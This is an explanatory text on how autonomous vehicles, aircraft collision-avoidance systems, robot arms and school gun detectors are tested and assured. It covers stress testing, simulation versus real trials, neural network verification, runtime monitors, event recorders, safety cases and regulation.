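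In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used software to generate test cases in simulation, then tried some of them with a real car. In their scenario, the car turned right while a pedestrian began crossing the road, hesitated and then continued. The software varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they paused. It also calculated how close each simulated run came to breaking a safety rule. The researchers then ran selected cases on a test track in California with a pedestrian dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 percent were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy, while 93.3 percent of the cases that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

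### Searching for likely failures

Random simulation is slow when failures are very rare. A search for any crash can always find one, but it may be a crash that no driver could avoid, such as when an oncoming car swerves across the line at the last moment.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft get too close. A search program controlled whatever the pilots did when they had no instructions from the system. It learned by trial and error to maximise a score of roughly this form:

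score = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T + outcome

Each p is the probability of what happened at one step, according to a model built from radar records, so the logarithms add up to the log probability of the whole encounter. The outcome is a bonus if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Otherwise it is a penalty that grows with their closest distance. The program therefore searches for near collisions that do not require bizarre flying.

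The test program found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. These are not failure rates, because the researchers chose dangerous starting positions and the program was designed to search for near collisions. Most cases needed very unusual manoeuvres, but one pointed to a real weakness. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and if one gets conflicting messages from two others, it normally stays level while they go round it. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three got conflicting messages, so none moved out of the way. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

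Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side to look for encounters in which only one of them failed. In ordinary simulations, ACAS X had 17 to 54 percent fewer near collisions than TCAS. The search still found 28 flight paths on which only ACAS X failed, compared with 39 on which only TCAS failed.

Engineers could use the same comparison for software updates, running the old and new versions of a driving system through the same scenes to look for cases that only the new one gets wrong. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adapted the basic search to cars. A side-by-side search might have exposed the school-bus fault before Waymo released it, but only if the simulator included stopped school buses and the engineers had counted driving past one as a failure. Even when a search finds no failures, the program may have missed some.

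### Red-teaming a robot arm

A red team is a group that tries to make a system fail before opponents or chance events do. Red teaming a robot usually means running slow physical trials. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the results of such trials from edited photographs.

The researchers used a robot arm that picked up objects from a table. An image generator altered pictures from its cameras, for example by turning the light blue or adding a person, and a second model discarded bad edits. The researchers measured how far each edited picture was from familiar ones, using the numbers inside the robot's network instead of the raw pixels. The arm failed about 35 percent of the time in normal conditions, so they set a threshold that flagged about 35 percent of normal pictures. They used the share of edited pictures above that threshold to predict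 how often the arm would fail in the new conditions.

More than 500 real trials followed, covering 12 changes and two control networks. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut one network's success rate from about 65 to 10 percent, while a person standing nearby made little difference. The method predicted the order correctly, though most people would probably have guessed the reverse. Its predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one network and 19 for the other.

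Majumdar and colleagues consider these errors roughly within the noise of about 20 trials per condition. That is fair for the 10-point error, since chance alone would produce an average error of about 9 points even if the predictions were perfect, but it is too generous for the 19-point error. The predictions were still useful. After the researchers collected about an hour of extra demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the lowest predicted success, success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold.

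The method can only find weaknesses that show up in a picture. It would not reveal that the arm drops a mug filled with sand, because the mug looks the same as an empty one.

### From simulation to the world

Simulators can include weight, but they model other things inaccurately. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran five control systems on 45 arrangements of household objects, in a simulator and on a cheap real robot arm. None had trained on real data from his setup.

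| Control system | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, using Galaxea 0.5 to grasp | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24% | 16% |

The simulator ranked all five correctly, so it would have helped a buyer choose between them, but it was a poor guide to whether any of them was good enough. Of the 126 attempts that succeeded in simulation, 57 failed on the real arm. One reason was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place.

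A developer can't correct for this by subtracting 20 points from every simulated score, because other simulators err in the opposite direction. In *DREAM* (2026), success was mostly 7 to 14 points lower in simulation than in reality. *X2Real* (2026) reports a robot that put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70 percent of real attempts but never in simulation. In the pedestrian tests by Fremont and colleagues, safe results in simulation were more reliable than failures, whereas in Hickok's experiment the failures usually carried over to reality. A developer therefore needs some real trials to find out how a particular simulator errs, and should repeat them after changing the task.

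### Proving that a network cannot fail

Formal verification can cover every possible input at once, including those that no tester would think of. Suppose a tiny network sets how hard a vehicle brakes, y, from its distance to an obstacle, x, on a scale from 0 to 1:

y = max(0, 1 − x) + max(0, x − 0.2)

Each "max" is one unit of the network, which outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes it on. An engineer can prove that y never drops below 0.5 by checking every case for a counterexample. The first unit's input is never negative in this range, so only the other unit has two cases. If x is below 0.2, that unit outputs zero and y = 1 − x, which is more than 0.8. If x is 0.2 or more, y = 1 − x + x − 0.2 = 0.8. Neither case allows a y below 0.5, which proves the claim for all of the infinitely many distances in the range.

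A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible cases, a number with 91 digits. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that the general problem belongs to a class with no known efficient method. Their program, also called Reluplex, avoided most of the cases by splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary. The first unit above, for example, needed no splitting.

Katz and colleagues used a method for proving how neural networks behave on 45 networks of 300 units each, from an early collision-avoidance system for drones. These networks take in the speeds and courses of two aircraft and advise whether to turn. Katz and colleagues proved things that no number of test flights could have shown, for example that the networks would always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft was far enough away, and never if it was close and on a collision course.

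Even a correct proof about each piece of advice does not guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, near collisions often resulted from a sequence of events, such as two aircraft crossing in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot took to respond, and a proof about the network alone does not cover the pilot's response.

Verification tools now handle much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 competition with benchmarks ranging from the drone networks to image classifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on what each unit can output and splits the problem into cases only where those limits are too loose. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, because a false proof is worse than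 no proof. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

The organizers also had to tighten the competition's rules because computers round numbers. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that violated a property by a tiny margin, so one tool could prove the property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. Rounding still matters outside the competition, since a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not quite hold for the chip in a car.

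For image classifiers, the property usually proved is that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than some small amount ε. This rules out the faintest adversarial changes to one particular photograph, but it falls far short of proving that a car never misses a pedestrian. "The other aircraft is close" is easy to write as a formula because distance is one of the drone network's inputs. A car's camera supplies only pixel values, and the car needs a network because nobody has a formula for which combinations of them show a pedestrian.

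Engineers can write clearer rules for the later steps of driving, such as "do not plan a path through a detected solid object". This rule would have covered the Phoenix pole, which the software had detected, but not a pedestrian whom the software never put on its list of objects. A car that always followed the rule might also swerve dangerously to avoid a cardboard box.

### Monitors for unfamiliar conditions

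Since no test can include every scene, some systems also have a runtime monitor, a separate check that stops the system or asks for help when conditions look unfamiliar. The distance measure that Majumdar and colleagues used on edited pictures could detect unfamiliar conditions in live ones. The monitor also needs a threshold for when to act. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book, provides a threshold that comes with a guarantee.

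Suppose an engineer measures the strangeness of 99 ordinary pictures and puts the threshold at the 95th lowest score. When another ordinary picture arrives, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent. In general, to keep false alarms to a share α, the engineer takes n ordinary pictures and uses the score ranked

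(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

counting from the lowest. The method works for any network and any measure of strangeness, even a bad one.

The guarantee limits false alarms on ordinary pictures but does not ensure that the monitor will flag strange ones. A Marine under a cardboard box might get much the same score as an empty field with a box in it. The guarantee also requires the new picture to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the pictures were equally likely to arrive in any order. That condition fails if a school moves its cameras or winter comes, and the false alarm rate may then rise far above 5 percent.

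Even a 5 percent false-alarm rate would make the monitor useless in a car, because at ten pictures a second it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. To get only one false alarm in ten hours of driving, the engineer would have to set α to 1 in 360,000, and by the formula would then need about 360,000 ordinary pictures. Successive frames of a video are too alike to count separately, so the engineer would need footage from a very large number of drives.

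Conformal prediction is more practical when a robot makes a few slow decisions. In 2023 Allen Ren and colleagues used it to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model proposes several next steps with a confidence for each, perhaps 0.50 for the plastic bowl, 0.41 for the metal one and 0.05 for something else. The robot keeps every step with a confidence above a threshold, say 0.20. If only one is left, it goes ahead. Here two are left, so it asks which bowl the person meant.

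The researchers set the threshold using scenes in which they knew the right step, so that the steps the robot keeps include the right one in at least, say, 85 percent of similar scenes. This rate is an average, so it could be 95 percent for sorting fruit and 50 percent for anything involving metal. When the robot leaves out the right step, it may keep only one wrong step and never ask for help. The guarantee also holds only if the person who is asked gives the right answer, and Waymo's remote assistant in Austin gave a wrong one.

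### Records for later inquiry

When testing and monitoring have both failed, investigators need to know what the system sensed and did. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, that keeps a timestamped record of its sensor data, decisions and actions. According to Robohub's *Trustworthy robots* (2022), Anouk van Maris of the University of the West of England was developing one that would also help explain the robot's decisions.

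Recorded data made the account of the Tempe crash possible, including how often Uber's software changed its classification of the pedestrian. If a recorder stores the original picture and the exact software version, an engineer can rerun the decision on edited pictures and use the results as evidence in an audit, although the recorder does not make the neural network readable.

The legal minimum can be much lower. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's help, requires a record of events such as when the system switched on and when it prompted the driver to take over. This record helps establish whether the car or the person was driving, but not why the car made a mistake. Access to records matters as much as storing them. The picture that led armed police to Kenwood High School still exists, but Omnilert has not released it.

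### Safety cases and standards

Test results, proofs and monitors each cover part of the risk, and someone has to judge whether together they are enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One branch might claim that a car will not enter deep water because it detects standing water, estimates the depth and stops in time. Test results would support each of those three claims. An assessor can then ask what happens at night, or whether anyone repeated the tests after the last update.

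Three documents guide this work for road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers products that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment but sets no pass mark, such as a maximum crash rate. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, which describes the Phoenix crash well. It calls for reducing both known dangerous situations and those not yet discovered. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, adds guidance on machine learning, including how to choose and check training data. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard.

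A safety case can also become paperwork that nobody questions. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found it full of errors. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. An independent assessor has to be willing to look for reasons a safety case is wrong.

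Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, distinguish "hard assurances", which are evidence that a system meets its specification, from "soft assurances", which are meant to influence users' trust. A safety case is a hard assurance, and a friendly voice in a driverless taxi is a soft one. Passengers mostly encounter soft assurances, so they depend on someone else having checked the hard ones.

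### Who has to approve

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve driving systems before deployment, though states can require permits, as California does. NHTSA's main power is to investigate suspected defects and order recalls once vehicles are on the road. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The agency opened an investigation five days later (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). It sought to determine whether the car had shown appropriate caution given the time of day and the children nearby, which a crash rate or a formula cannot fully establish.

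A recall does not guarantee that a company will fix the problem, since school-bus incidents continued after Waymo's fix. Regulators also lack basic data. IIHS notes that companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and it considers the present system too weak to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

European countries check more before deployment. Under EU rules from 2022, an approval authority examines a manufacturer's safety evidence and tests a fully automated vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a goal that such vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average for all drivers, which includes people who drive drunk or while looking at a phone.

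The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output, and to come with instructions that state its accuracy and the known conditions in which it may cause harm. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and providers must help them stay aware of automation bias. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification until two people have separately confirmed it.

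These duties are sensible, but experiments on overreliance give little reason to think that telling people about automation bias will prevent it. The Act also excludes military systems, and most of its high-risk rules do not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval law. The duties for uses such as biometric identification were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

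### Testing a gun detector

Vendors of school gun detectors face much weaker requirements. No US federal rule requires them to publish a safety case or a miss rate before a school starts using the software. Even the AI Act might not help, because a camera that detects guns without identifying anyone does not clearly fall under any of its listed high-risk uses.

Gun-detection software is much easier to test than a self-driving car, so difficulty is no excuse for skipping the tests. A car company needs hundreds of millions of miles of driving to draw any conclusion about deaths, but a tester can walk past a camera with an unloaded gun as often as necessary. If the software caught all of 300 staged passes in an empty school, at different distances and in different light, that would be enough to show a miss rate below 1 percent for such passes. If it missed 30, the true rate would probably be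 between 7 and 14 percent. The tester should also vary the person, the weapon and how they hold it, since 300 passes by the same person in the same corridor would be nearly the same trial repeated.

False alarms would be even easier to count. A district could run the software on its own cameras for a week before the service starts, with nobody acting on the alerts. If there were about ten false alerts a day, the district would know the rate to within about 25 percent. It could then mix the pictures from those alerts with pictures from the staged passes, show them to the people who will review real alerts, and see how many of each kind they judge correctly.
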